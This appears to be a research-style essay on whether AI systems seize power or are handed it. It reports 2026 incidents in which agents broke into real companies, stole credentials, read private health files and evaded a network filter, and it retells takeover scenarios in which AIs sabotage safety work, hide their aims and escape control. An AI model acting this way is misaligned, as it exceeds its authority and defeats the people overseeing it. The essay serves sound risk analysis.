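Claude's breach of three companies was still a seizure, but it is weaker evidence of a willingness to override people than the Hugging Face attack. According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, all three models wrongly assumed that they were still in a simulation, whereas many of OpenAI's agents knew they were attacking a real company. *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) adds that the models behaved differently from each other once there was evidence that the targets were real. A model's response to such evidence is a better indication of its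 restraint than the original break-in.

The earliest of these incidents took place in April, but Anthropic did not discover it until July. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026) reports that two of the three organisations had not noticed anything. The number of known incidents therefore depends partly on how hard developers look for them, and companies that have reported none may not have checked.

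The agents that exceeded their limits in 10 of AISI's 122 runs also had live internet access, so they did not need to break out of an isolated computer. People gave them this connection, and the agents took only the access that went beyond their limits. An internet connection makes such limits easy to exceed, because an agent is then technically able to contact millions of systems that it has no permission to use.

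In another case, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Anyone may read the public pages of a public website, but that permission does not cover files the owner means to keep private. If the portal would have given the files to any visitor who asked for them, its operators gave the agent access by mistake, and the agent used it. If the agent had to get around a login or another barrier, it took the access itself. In either case, the operators could close the gap afterwards but could not take back what the agent had read, which matters more for health records than for the answers to a test.

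### Whether any agent gained lasting power over people

For a few days, the agents at Hugging Face had power over people in Bales's sense, because they could have disrupted services that Hugging Face's staff and customers relied on. One agent noticed that it could restart or delete the company's machines and decided against it on ethical grounds, though it went on using stolen credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models or datasets.

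That power ended when Hugging Face cancelled the credentials. The agents still running there barely resisted. One guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait until it recovered. The attack had already lost most of its force early on 12 July, when many of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they suspect that an outside process shut the agents down before they had finished.

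The agents could break into other people's computers, but they depended on OpenAI's computers to run. A system that meant to hold on to power would first have to end that dependence, and none of the agents' known motives gave them a reason to try. The other three cases were smaller, and in none of them is an agent known to have kept control of anything that people wanted back. The four incidents show that present systems can seize access and sometimes do, but not that any of them could keep it once people had noticed. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" and feared that it might be the last.

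On 19 July, near the end of the attack, agents running on a different OpenAI model came across materials that earlier agents had left in the software store. They used them to make themselves administrators of the store, as the earlier agents had done six days before. This suggests that switching off the agents that stole a key may not end the access if other agents can still find the key.

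## Observed delegation to AI systems, and cases in which it was withdrawn

The agents at Hugging Face stole much of their access, but most AI agents work with permissions that people deliberately gave them. During 2026, some companies handed over a great deal of work this way, though we can't tell from the amount of work how much authority they handed over. A civil servant may draft every letter a minister sends while the minister still decides what to sign. But if the minister starts signing the letters without reading them, the civil servant is in effect deciding, even if the decision is formally the minister's.

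### What AI companies have handed over

In October 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

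These figures measure who wrote the code, not who decided what to build or whether to use it. An engineer who asks for a feature, reads Claude's version and accepts it has delegated the writing and much of the problem-solving, but not the final decision. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

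Anthropic's R&D Automation Index comes closer to measuring authority. The index, described in *AI is now building AI* (Raj, 2026), rates research tasks from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no human is involved. At AL3, AI does large chunks of the work under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

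"Leads" therefore means less than it would for a human manager. In one project, Anthropic gave Claude agents an open problem about how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The agents designed every experiment and closed 97% of a gap in performance. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of it in a week. But people had chosen the problem and decided how to score the results.

How much supervision people provide is harder to tell. According to Raj, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any given time in August. An automated monitor checks each action before the agent carries it out. That month it blocked roughly 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. Another system flags about 100,000 records a week for further review, and only about 50 of these reach a person. Engineers provide some further oversight because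 they see part of what their own agents do. Still, automated systems choose which of the 100,000 records people see, so the reviewers depend on those systems as Aguirre's slow chief executive depends on her staff.

Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. This suggests that employees still make many decisions while the agents work. A company might want employees to make fewer, because an agent that spends 80 minutes of a 100-minute job waiting could finish in 20 if it never had to ask.

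It is already impractical for Anthropic employees to read everything their AI agents produce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) estimates that doing so would take even non-technical employees half their working week. By August, employees' agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Employees have responded by building tools to keep track of their agents. One employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". That employee is entitled to take the work back but may find it hard to do so.

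### Who checks the figures

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026), Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records and used its own models to make the ratings. Outsiders have little to compare the results with. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes public information on the automation of AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

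In May 2026, METR reviewed the AI research portion of an Anthropic risk report and judged that the evidence did not adequately support the report's conclusion (METR, 2026). It thought that Anthropic's survey of how employees used its models provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse.

METR had much better access for a study it published in November, including results for unreleased models and interviews with staff. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026) reports METR's overall estimate that by October 2026, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. A narrower calculation using only Anthropic's own benchmark index gave 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of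 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, but was very unsure of that share. It also found that researchers used the models mainly as assistants, which is consistent with the index, in which about three quarters of the work falls below the "leads" level.

Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but withholding these details means the public will know least about delegation where it matters most.

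### A software company that doubled its output

AI developers are not typical employers. In August 2026, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported that the share of US firms using AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on the same Census Bureau question. A firm can count as a user without letting AI decide anything, so fewer firms will have delegated authority to it. These figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction of slow diffusion, but they don't measure how much authority a firm delegates once it starts.

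*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can review before it is final. The study covers 196,212 pull requests and records on 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

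| | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

AI probably did not cause all of the increase in output. He et al. compared developers with their coworkers in the same month and estimated that using AI made a developer about 1.5 times as productive by this measure. The developers chose when to start using AI, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

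The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold. For every 100 requests at the start, people reviewed 89 and did not review 11. By the end, there were 310, of which people reviewed about 211 and did not review about 99. These figures suggest that the number of reviewed requests more than doubled while the number of unreviewed requests rose about ninefold, but they are rough because the shares and the total may not start from exactly the same month.

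People seem to have skipped reviews because they ran out of time, not because they distrusted human reviewers or had decided that AI's work needed no checking. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as much to review. AI-authored requests were no less likely to get a human review than other requests by the same developer in the same month, and they received slightly more human comments. Near the end of the period, however, the company began to delegate decisions as well as work, by letting automated systems approve some changes.

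None of this caused an obvious fall in quality. The share of requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and He and colleagues found no sign that developers had to fix AI-authored changes unusually often. These results are evidence against the view that dropping human review would cause immediate trouble.

The revert figures don't show that human review was unnecessary, because people revert a change only after noticing a problem, and they may notice fewer problems if they read less of the code. The study also had no data on security flaws, service failures or how hard the code will be to maintain. A rare but very serious mistake might not appear in 28 months of records, just as Sabien's unsupervised trading firm could have years of excellent results before its worst day. Good results would also encourage the company to review even less.

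Other software projects show a similar pattern, though less clearly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for requests that did, but this gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for it. Among "fleet operators", whose work is the most automated, the review rate fell below 30%. The rate for these same contributors was already only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so AI can't explain all of the difference.

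In open-source projects, which often accept contributions from strangers, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests produced jointly by a person and an AI system closed without any explicit review. Those from people with little or no responsibility for the code went through faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members.

### Public authority

Governments have been slower to delegate decisions, even when they have claimed otherwise. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his cabinet. Diella had been helping people obtain documents through a government website. Rama said it would gradually take over decisions on public tenders and make them free of corruption.

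Diella had much less legal authority than its title suggested. The presidential decree that appointed the government made Rama responsible for creating and running the "virtual" minister, so he answers for any decision made through Diella and can withdraw the system. Albania's constitution allows only people who could serve in parliament to become ministers, which excludes software, so the role Rama gave Diella is not a legal office. Its practical power would depend on whether officials checked its assessment of bids or just signed the contract it recommended.

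In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, that Israel's army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources said that an officer often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, even though the army knew that the system was wrong in roughly 10% of cases. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database that helped analysts compare intelligence.

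If the officers' account is right, people kept the formal authority to decide who would die but exercised little judgement. Twenty seconds is enough to catch an obvious error but not to examine the evidence. A commander could withdraw the delegation the next day by no longer using such a system, but nobody could undo a strike that had already happened.

The United States plans to use AI much more widely in military decisions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a Defense Department strategy to connect its forces through a shared command system. AI would organise and analyse incoming information with growing autonomy so that commanders could decide faster. The strategy also covers integrating nuclear command and communications. A commander with minutes to act would depend heavily on the system's description of the situation,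 even though nothing in the strategy lets AI order a nuclear launch.

### Deference in everyday conversations

People also hand over personal decisions, which no employer or competitor pushes them to delegate. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The team had Claude models classify the conversations to protect users' privacy.

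Researchers looked for conversations with Claude that could leave someone with false beliefs, or in which someone left moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI. Severe cases were rare. A severe risk of false beliefs was the most common kind, appearing in 0.076% of conversations (about one in 1,300). In 0.048%, there were signs that the user's beliefs had become distorted, and in 0.018%, signs that the user had acted against their own values. The last two figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never come back to say so.

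Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of false beliefs. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of one of the three problems, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Some users asked for complete romantic messages, including when to send them, and apparently used them almost unchanged. A few later regretted messages they had sent, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

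Users rated these conversations higher than average, which supports Sabien's view that people often hand over decisions gladly. A model trained on such ratings could learn to encourage dependence. Among conversations that users chose to rate, the share with at least a moderate risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, but one possibility is that different people started leaving ratings.

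This is far from AI having power over society. Someone who lets Claude write one message can write the next one alone, and following advice is not necessarily a loss if the advice is good and reflects what the person values. The larger risk that Kulveit and colleagues describe would require people to lose the choice to do things without AI.

### Taking authority back

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both withdrew some of the permissions they had given their AI systems. OpenAI paused some training after its agents attacked Hugging Face (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, 2026). In August, it announced that for two weeks it had stopped using trial and error to train models for deployment. It also postponed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so the pause does not seem to have delayed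 the company much.

A broader pause followed in September, after an agent got around a network filter during training. OpenAI said it would stop all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. It set no end date and said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards, so OpenAI itself would decide when to restore its systems' permissions. AISI's December results for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that work on the series had resumed by then.

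OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Shelving the release probably cost OpenAI sales, but no hospital or bank had come to rely on the model, and declining to give a system authority is much easier than taking it away once people use the system.

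Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests of its models and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks that summer. These environments are simulated settings where a model practises tasks. As at OpenAI, the people who withdrew the permission owned the computers and did not need customers or rivals to agree.

These pauses are evidence against the idea that competition makes it impossible for a developer to stop, but they were a mild test of it. Sabien's "fabricated option" was switching off AI that society already depends on, whereas both companies mainly interrupted work on future models. The pauses also lasted only weeks, and serious doubts about a model's goals might take years to settle.

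Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its self-imposed rules for developing more capable models, committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor and Transformer, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports the argument Anthropic made in June that if one company paused alone, another would take the lead. Anthropic therefore wants a system through which companies in several countries could slow down together and verify that the others had done so. The argument is reasonable, for much the same reason that a country may race when its rival does, though it is also convenient for a company that would rather not pause. The pledge no longer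 covers the situation in which it would have been hardest to keep. Anthropic's summer pause shows that it will still accept a short interruption without a pledge.

For most organisations, taking authority back would mean working more slowly permanently, rather than pausing for a few weeks. If staff at the company that He and colleagues studied reviewed no more requests than they did in April 2026, the company would have to cut its output by about a quarter to return to reviewing 89% of requests. It would have to cut its output by nearly half to restore the earlier share of requests that received written comments.

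## Scenarios and expert estimates

When OpenAI and Anthropic paused work in 2026, hardly anyone depended on the models concerned. Researchers have written scenarios, detailed stories about how AI systems could come to hold power, to explore what might happen if people waited longer to pause. The best known, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as its AI systems take on more and more of its research. In October 2027 the story splits into a "slowdown" ending, in which people keep control, and a "race" ending, in which they lose it.

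### The race ending of AI 2027

People grant the AI systems their first powers. In mid-2027, OpenBrain starts asking a system called Agent-3 for strategic advice, and trusts it more as its short-term recommendations turn out well. By September a stronger system, Agent-4, runs much of the company's daily work and handles its cybersecurity. OpenBrain's leaders give it this access knowingly and for a good reason, since Agent-4 is an excellent hacker and Chinese spies have already stolen an earlier model.

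The leaders don't know that training has given Agent-4 its own goals, including gaining influence and avoiding shutdown. It sabotages the small part of safety research that might expose it, and it plans to make the next system, Agent-5, loyal to itself rather than to OpenBrain. Nobody authorised this, so it is a seizure, although Agent-4 uses access that people gave it.

Researchers then notice signs of the sabotage. In October they ask a committee of company and government representatives to stop using Agent-4. The evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is only two months behind, so the committee votes 6–4 to continue. In this case people give the AI power after being warned, and two members could have reversed the decision by changing their votes.

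In November, Agent-5 hides whatever would alarm the committee and supplies evidence that encourages trust. OpenBrain then gives it more autonomy in product development, lobbying and military research. The committee formally approves all this, but it relies on evidence that Agent-5 has rigged, so Agent-5 is seizing power, as in the case where the IT manager gave away the password.

By December, senior officials are talking to Agent-5 for hours a day. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe that month as probably the last in which people had a plausible chance of controlling their future. Agent-5 could perhaps stage an open coup, but people might still switch it off, so it waits. In 2028 it persuades American generals to let it into their weapons systems, while a Chinese AI system makes the same case in Beijing. In 2029 the two countries agree to replace both systems with a joint successor, not knowing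 that it will serve the goals of the AI systems that designed it. Governments let the successor build on land where people live, and in mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

The killing comes about two and a half years after people have probably lost control, so anyone watching only for an open attack would notice far too late. The decisions that could have changed the outcome were much more ordinary ones about who should run the company's cybersecurity and whether to suspend a useful system on incomplete evidence. OpenBrain's leaders made both in the hope of beating China, so they fit Aguirre's description of builders who lose the power they expected to gain.

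Kokotajlo and colleagues say their scenario would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, so they don't assume that a superintelligence could persuade anyone of anything. This makes Agent-5 more plausible, but the scenario then depends more on a committee that keeps trusting its AI systems after its own researchers have reported sabotage. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 is some evidence against this, though OpenBrain would find a pause harder because it relies on Agent-4 for security as well as research.

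### Scenarios that start differently

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI tell a story in which the AI system makes the first move. A company runs a new model, Sable, on a vast number of chips to work on difficult maths problems. Sable works out that it could achieve more with more resources and hides this from its developers. After the company puts it to work for customers, Sable copies itself onto computers the company doesn't control. The hidden copy raises money, recruits human helpers and eventually causes a pandemic. People then give AI systems more computing power to look for treatments.

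Even this story, written by people who expect AI to take power, relies on humans giving it some. The company gives Sable access to its customers, as it would with any product, and frightened people around the world later give it more computers. The second transfer resembles the grant of emergency powers in 1940, except that Sable secretly caused the emergency.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano describes the opposite order of events in *What failure looks like* (2019), with people delegating first because AI is very good at reaching any target they can measure. For example, a police force might use AI to reduce complaints about crime, and the system might hide failures and discourage complaints because that works better than preventing crime. As more institutions work this way, people find it harder to see what is going wrong or to fix it. Christiano thinks people may never all agree that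 things have gone badly wrong.

The second part of Christiano's story is sudden. Some systems may have learned in training to seek influence. While they depend on people's approval, they make themselves useful and look harmless. Their incentives change once society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. Such a failure would most likely happen during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. Carlsmith's framework predicts the same timing, since a system has most reason to rebel when it is likely to win. Christiano also describes a quiet version in which military leaders give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it.

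Christiano told the podcast AXRP (2021) that delegating on this scale would be like having hired 100 billion employees. People could not go back, he said, because they would have no other way to get the work done and because the "employees" could stop them.

In Alex Kastner's scenario *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (AI Futures Project, 2025), a human starts the takeover. OpenBrain's chief executive fears that the government will push him aside, so in August 2027 he orders an AI system to make the company's future models secretly loyal to him. He already has much of the access he needs, and a few employees give him the rest because he says he is investigating spies. When a government committee takes charge later that year, the models only appear to obey it. They help him absorb rival American projects, and he ends up as the real power behind the president.

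Kastner assumes that developers can give a system the goals they want but can't reliably check which goals it has. He admits that these two assumptions are in tension. If nobody can check, even the executive can't tell a loyal system that is helping him seize power from a disloyal one that is using him and will turn on him later.

| Scenario | Who moves first | What people hand over | When reversal becomes impossible |
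|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | People, by delegating research and security | Company operations, political influence, weapons | Probably after December 2027 |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | The AI system, by hiding its aims | Access to customers, later more computers | Probably soon after a copy escapes unnoticed |
| *What failure looks like* | People, by delegating measurable tasks | Much of business, policing and government | When society can't recover from many systems failing at once |
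| The chief executive's takeover | The chief executive | Administrator access, later rivals' computers | Largely by the end of August 2027 |

People hand over something important in all four stories, which differ mainly in whether someone, human or AI, already intends to misuse it. Their agreement about the handover is weaker evidence than four independent forecasts would be, because the writers belong to a small community that reads and comments on each other's work. Kastner wrote his scenario with the organisation behind *AI 2027* and borrowed the fictional company and dates from that work.

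### Why a vivid scenario is weak evidence

Adding detail makes a story more convincing but less likely to come true. If a scenario has 20 steps, and each has a 90% chance of following from the ones before, the whole scenario has about a 12% chance. People often miss this, as the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in an experiment published in 1983. They asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off relations, and another group how likely it was that this would happen and the Soviet Union would invade Poland. The second group gave a higher probability, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone.

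Eli Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague claims are more likely to be true, but he thinks working through a specific story is valuable even if that story is unlikely. He and his co-authors ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people. This probably removed some implausible steps, but it couldn't show what a superintelligence would do, which they compare to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

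The total probability of losing control can be high even if each story is unlikely. If there were 50 mutually exclusive ways for people to lose control, each with a 0.5% chance, the total would be 25%. Christiano accepts that any precise vision of catastrophe is "highly unlikely", but expects things to go badly if training often produces systems that seek influence and people can't weed them out. Kastner likewise calls his story one of a few that seem about equally likely to him. His colleagues' guesses for the probability that a chief executive becomes dictator of the world through AI range from 2% to 20%, assuming no AI takeover happens first.

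Scenarios are useful for finding out what an outcome depends on. Kastner's scenario, in which an executive attempts a takeover, requires one company to be far ahead, because competitors with equally good systems could resist or expose him. Researchers can check whether that condition holds long before anyone attempts a takeover.

### How AI 2027's predictions have turned out

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's first months with what happened. The authors, grading their own forecast, estimated that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted speed. At that rate, the rise from fully automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario places in 2027, would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors also expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, which would delay this period to between mid-2028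 and mid-2030.

The 65% figure combines very different results. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, was 74.5% in mid-2025, below the predicted 85%. That miss may mean little, because OpenAI reported in February 2026 that many of the benchmark's problems had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Counting every prediction equally gives 75%, but nearly half of the predictions were about computing power, so the 65% figure is averaged by category instead.

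Later figures are also mixed. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $55 billion in annualised revenue and a valuation of $2.5 trillion in 2026. In September 2026, Axios cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion, while Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

The scenario overstates the leading company's advantage, which affects who would gain power. It gives OpenBrain a lead of three to nine months over its competitors, but the AI Futures Project estimated in early 2026 that the leading American company was at most two months ahead. A smaller lead makes it harder for one executive, or one company's AI system, to outpace everyone else. It also makes a pause more likely to lose the leader its advantage, so a committee like OpenBrain's would have more reason to keep a suspicious system running.

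The grading provides little evidence about the scenario's most important claims, that officials would trust a superintelligence and that it would betray them. It covers 2025, when OpenBrain's systems are still unreliable assistants, and most of the measured predictions concern money, computing power and technical skill.

### Outside estimates of Carlsmith's premises

Carlsmith divides his argument into six premises, so critics can say exactly where they disagree. Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews from experts, whose overall estimates of the risk ranged from far below 1% to more than 70%. Soares, one of the reviewers, objected to the structure of the argument. He thinks many things must go right to avoid a catastrophe, but a chain of premises makes it seem that many things must go wrong to cause one. Carlsmith answered a similar criticism in the discussion of his *Draft report on existential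 risk from power-seeking AI*, pointing out that when a claim isn't broken into parts, it can be hard to see how many things it requires.

The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, how likely the premises were. They first answered alone, then questioned each other and revised their answers. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports the results. The superforecasters' figures are medians of their latest forecasts in May 2023, and each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true.

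| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Carlsmith (2021) | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can make the relevant systems affordably | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong reasons to do so | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to make | 40% | 58% |
| Deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 25% |
| Nearly everyone loses power for good | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
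| Overall | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters found the first half of the argument more likely than Carlsmith did. Multiplying their first three figures gives a 42% chance that developers will have strong reasons to build systems that are hard to make safe, compared with 21% for him. They disagreed with him most about whether AI systems that had already done enormous damage would go on to disempower nearly everyone. They gave this only a 5% chance, in effect expecting people to stop such systems or take the power back.

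The Hugging Face attack fits this view but is a weak test of the 5% estimate, because the agents made little effort to keep what they had taken.

Multiplying all six of the superforecasters' medians gives 0.2%, not 1%. Such a gap can arise even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose three forecasters judge two premises. One says 5% and 90%, another says 90% and 5%, and the third says 5% for both. The median for each premise is 5%, and multiplying those medians gives 0.25%. But multiplying each forecaster's own two estimates gives 4.5%, 4.5% and 0.25%, and the median of those is 4.5%.

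The estimates also depend on the question's wording and the period it covers. On a separate question, the superforecasters gave a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control artificial general intelligence by 2200, if developers built it by 2070. They gave a 40% chance that developers would build it by 2070. Together these figures imply a risk of about 2.4% from such systems, more than double the 1% in the table, though over a period 130 years longer.

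Carlsmith lowered his confidence in his own view only somewhat. The superforecasters' written arguments had not persuaded him much, and he doubted that a good record on short-term questions implies accuracy about events decades away. He also considered the last premise partly a question of ethics, where forecasting skill helps little. In the same discussion, a participant in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, another large exercise with superforecasters, said their group had barely argued. Low estimates from such exercises may therefore reflect less thought than their reputation suggests.

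### Surveys of researchers

Surveys reach more people but usually use broader questions. In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 machine-learning researchers. Some estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and their median answer was 5%. Others estimated the chance of the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control advanced AI, and their median answer was 10%. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Mentioning a cause seems to have made the danger easier to imagine, as mentioning the invasion of Poland did for the forecasters.

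Opinions also varied widely. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. But the questions didn't distinguish between routes to power, so someone who feared a violent takeover and someone who feared that people would slowly hand over power could both answer 10%.

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021), a smaller survey, does separate sudden takeover from gradual loss of influence. Of the 135 researchers contacted, 75 replied. Respondents assumed that AI had contributed to an existential catastrophe and divided the probability among five scenarios and an "other" category. One scenario was a single hostile system that "quickly becomes sufficiently capable for complete world domination". Two came from Christiano's story: a gradual loss of influence to systems that pursue measurable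 goals, and a takeover by systems that seek influence. The remaining two were war and deliberate misuse.

The median estimate was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for "other". (Medians need not add up to 100%.) As a group, then, researchers considered a sudden takeover and a gradual loss about equally likely, but they disagreed strongly with one another. Each scenario got 70% or more from at least one respondent, and 77% of respondents gave at least one scenario 5% or less. Respondents' median confidence rating was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

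About 69% had lowered their probability for the sudden takeover since entering the field. Clarke and colleagues warn that some may have done so because they decided another catastrophe would probably happen first, not because they found the takeover less plausible in itself.

These answers are from 2021, before companies had given AI agents much real work, and from people who had chosen to work on AI safety or governance. The scenarios also overlapped, and the definition of catastrophe was broad enough to include humanity making too little use of AI. More importantly, how fast people lose power is a separate question from whether they give it away. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, people hand over authority for months, the AI system deceives them throughout, and most of the killing takes a few hours. A respondent who expected that outcome would have had trouble choosing which scenario it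 belonged to.

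## What the difference implies for assessing risk

A single probability of losing power to AI gives people little idea of how to reduce that risk. A bank that fears a break-in by its own AI lending agent should pay for better security. But if its staff can no longer judge a loan without the agent, better security won't help, and the bank needs to train loan officers.

The chance that an AI system will seize power depends on what it can do, whether it is inclined to act against people's wishes, and what its permissions and surroundings let it get away with. Researchers can test much of this in a laboratory before anyone relies on the system. The risk from giving it power depends on how much authority people have delegated, how they and the system use that authority, and whether people can take it back. Testing the system can't settle these things, because they differ from one user to the next.

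Suppose two hospitals use the same model. In one, it drafts discharge letters, and doctors correct one in ten. In the other, it decides which patients get beds. Staff overrule one decision in 10,000, and nobody has run the wards without it for three years. A laboratory test of the model would give both hospitals the same result, but the second has delegated far more and would find it much harder to stop using the model. Its low rate of corrections could mean that the system is excellent or that staff aren't checking its decisions properly. The hospital could find out by planting some wrong decisions and counting how many the staff catch.

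### Adding up the two routes

Suppose, using invented figures for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that an AI system seizes lasting power and a 10% chance that people grant it so much that they can't take it back. If neither event affects the chance of the other, the chance of avoiding both is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so the risk of losing power is 19%. A safety programme that halved only the chance of a seizure would reduce the total risk to 14.5%, and one that ruled out seizures completely would still leave a risk of 10%.

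Access that people grant can help a system seize more, so the two routes are not independent. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face by starting from permissions OpenAI had given them. Suppose there is a 50% chance that people give a system broad access to companies and government, and a 20% chance either way that it tries to seize power. If an attempt succeeds 80% of the time with broad access and 20% of the time without it, the chance of a seizure is still 10%. Suppose also that if people grant broad access, there is a 20% chance they become unable to withdraw it, whether or not the system tries to seize anything. The risk of an irrevocable grant is then still 10%.

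| | Seizure | Irrevocable grant | Either or both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 10% | 10% | 18.4% |
| Half the chance that the system tries | 5% | 10% | 14.2% |
| Half the chance of broad access | 7% | 5% | 11.2% |

The total starts slightly below 19% because the two events now tend to happen together. Halving the chance of broad access lowers it more than halving the chance of an attempt, since broad access contributes to both risks. If access made no difference to whether an attempt succeeded, halving the chance of access would lower the total only to 14.5%.

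However, withholding access could give a system more reason to rebel. In Carlsmith's framework, rebelling becomes more attractive when the peaceful alternative gets worse. If restricting access raised the chance of an attempt from 20% to 30%, the total would be 14.3% instead of 11.2%, and over 40% of the benefit would disappear.

Such numbers can help people compare measures, but they do not estimate the actual risk. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also warns against using one formula that multiplies capability, autonomy and access for every kind of catastrophe, because how much each factor matters depends on the route to catastrophe. For example, a system with little autonomy could still be given power that people could not take back if a whole industry came to depend on its advice.

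### What current rules limit

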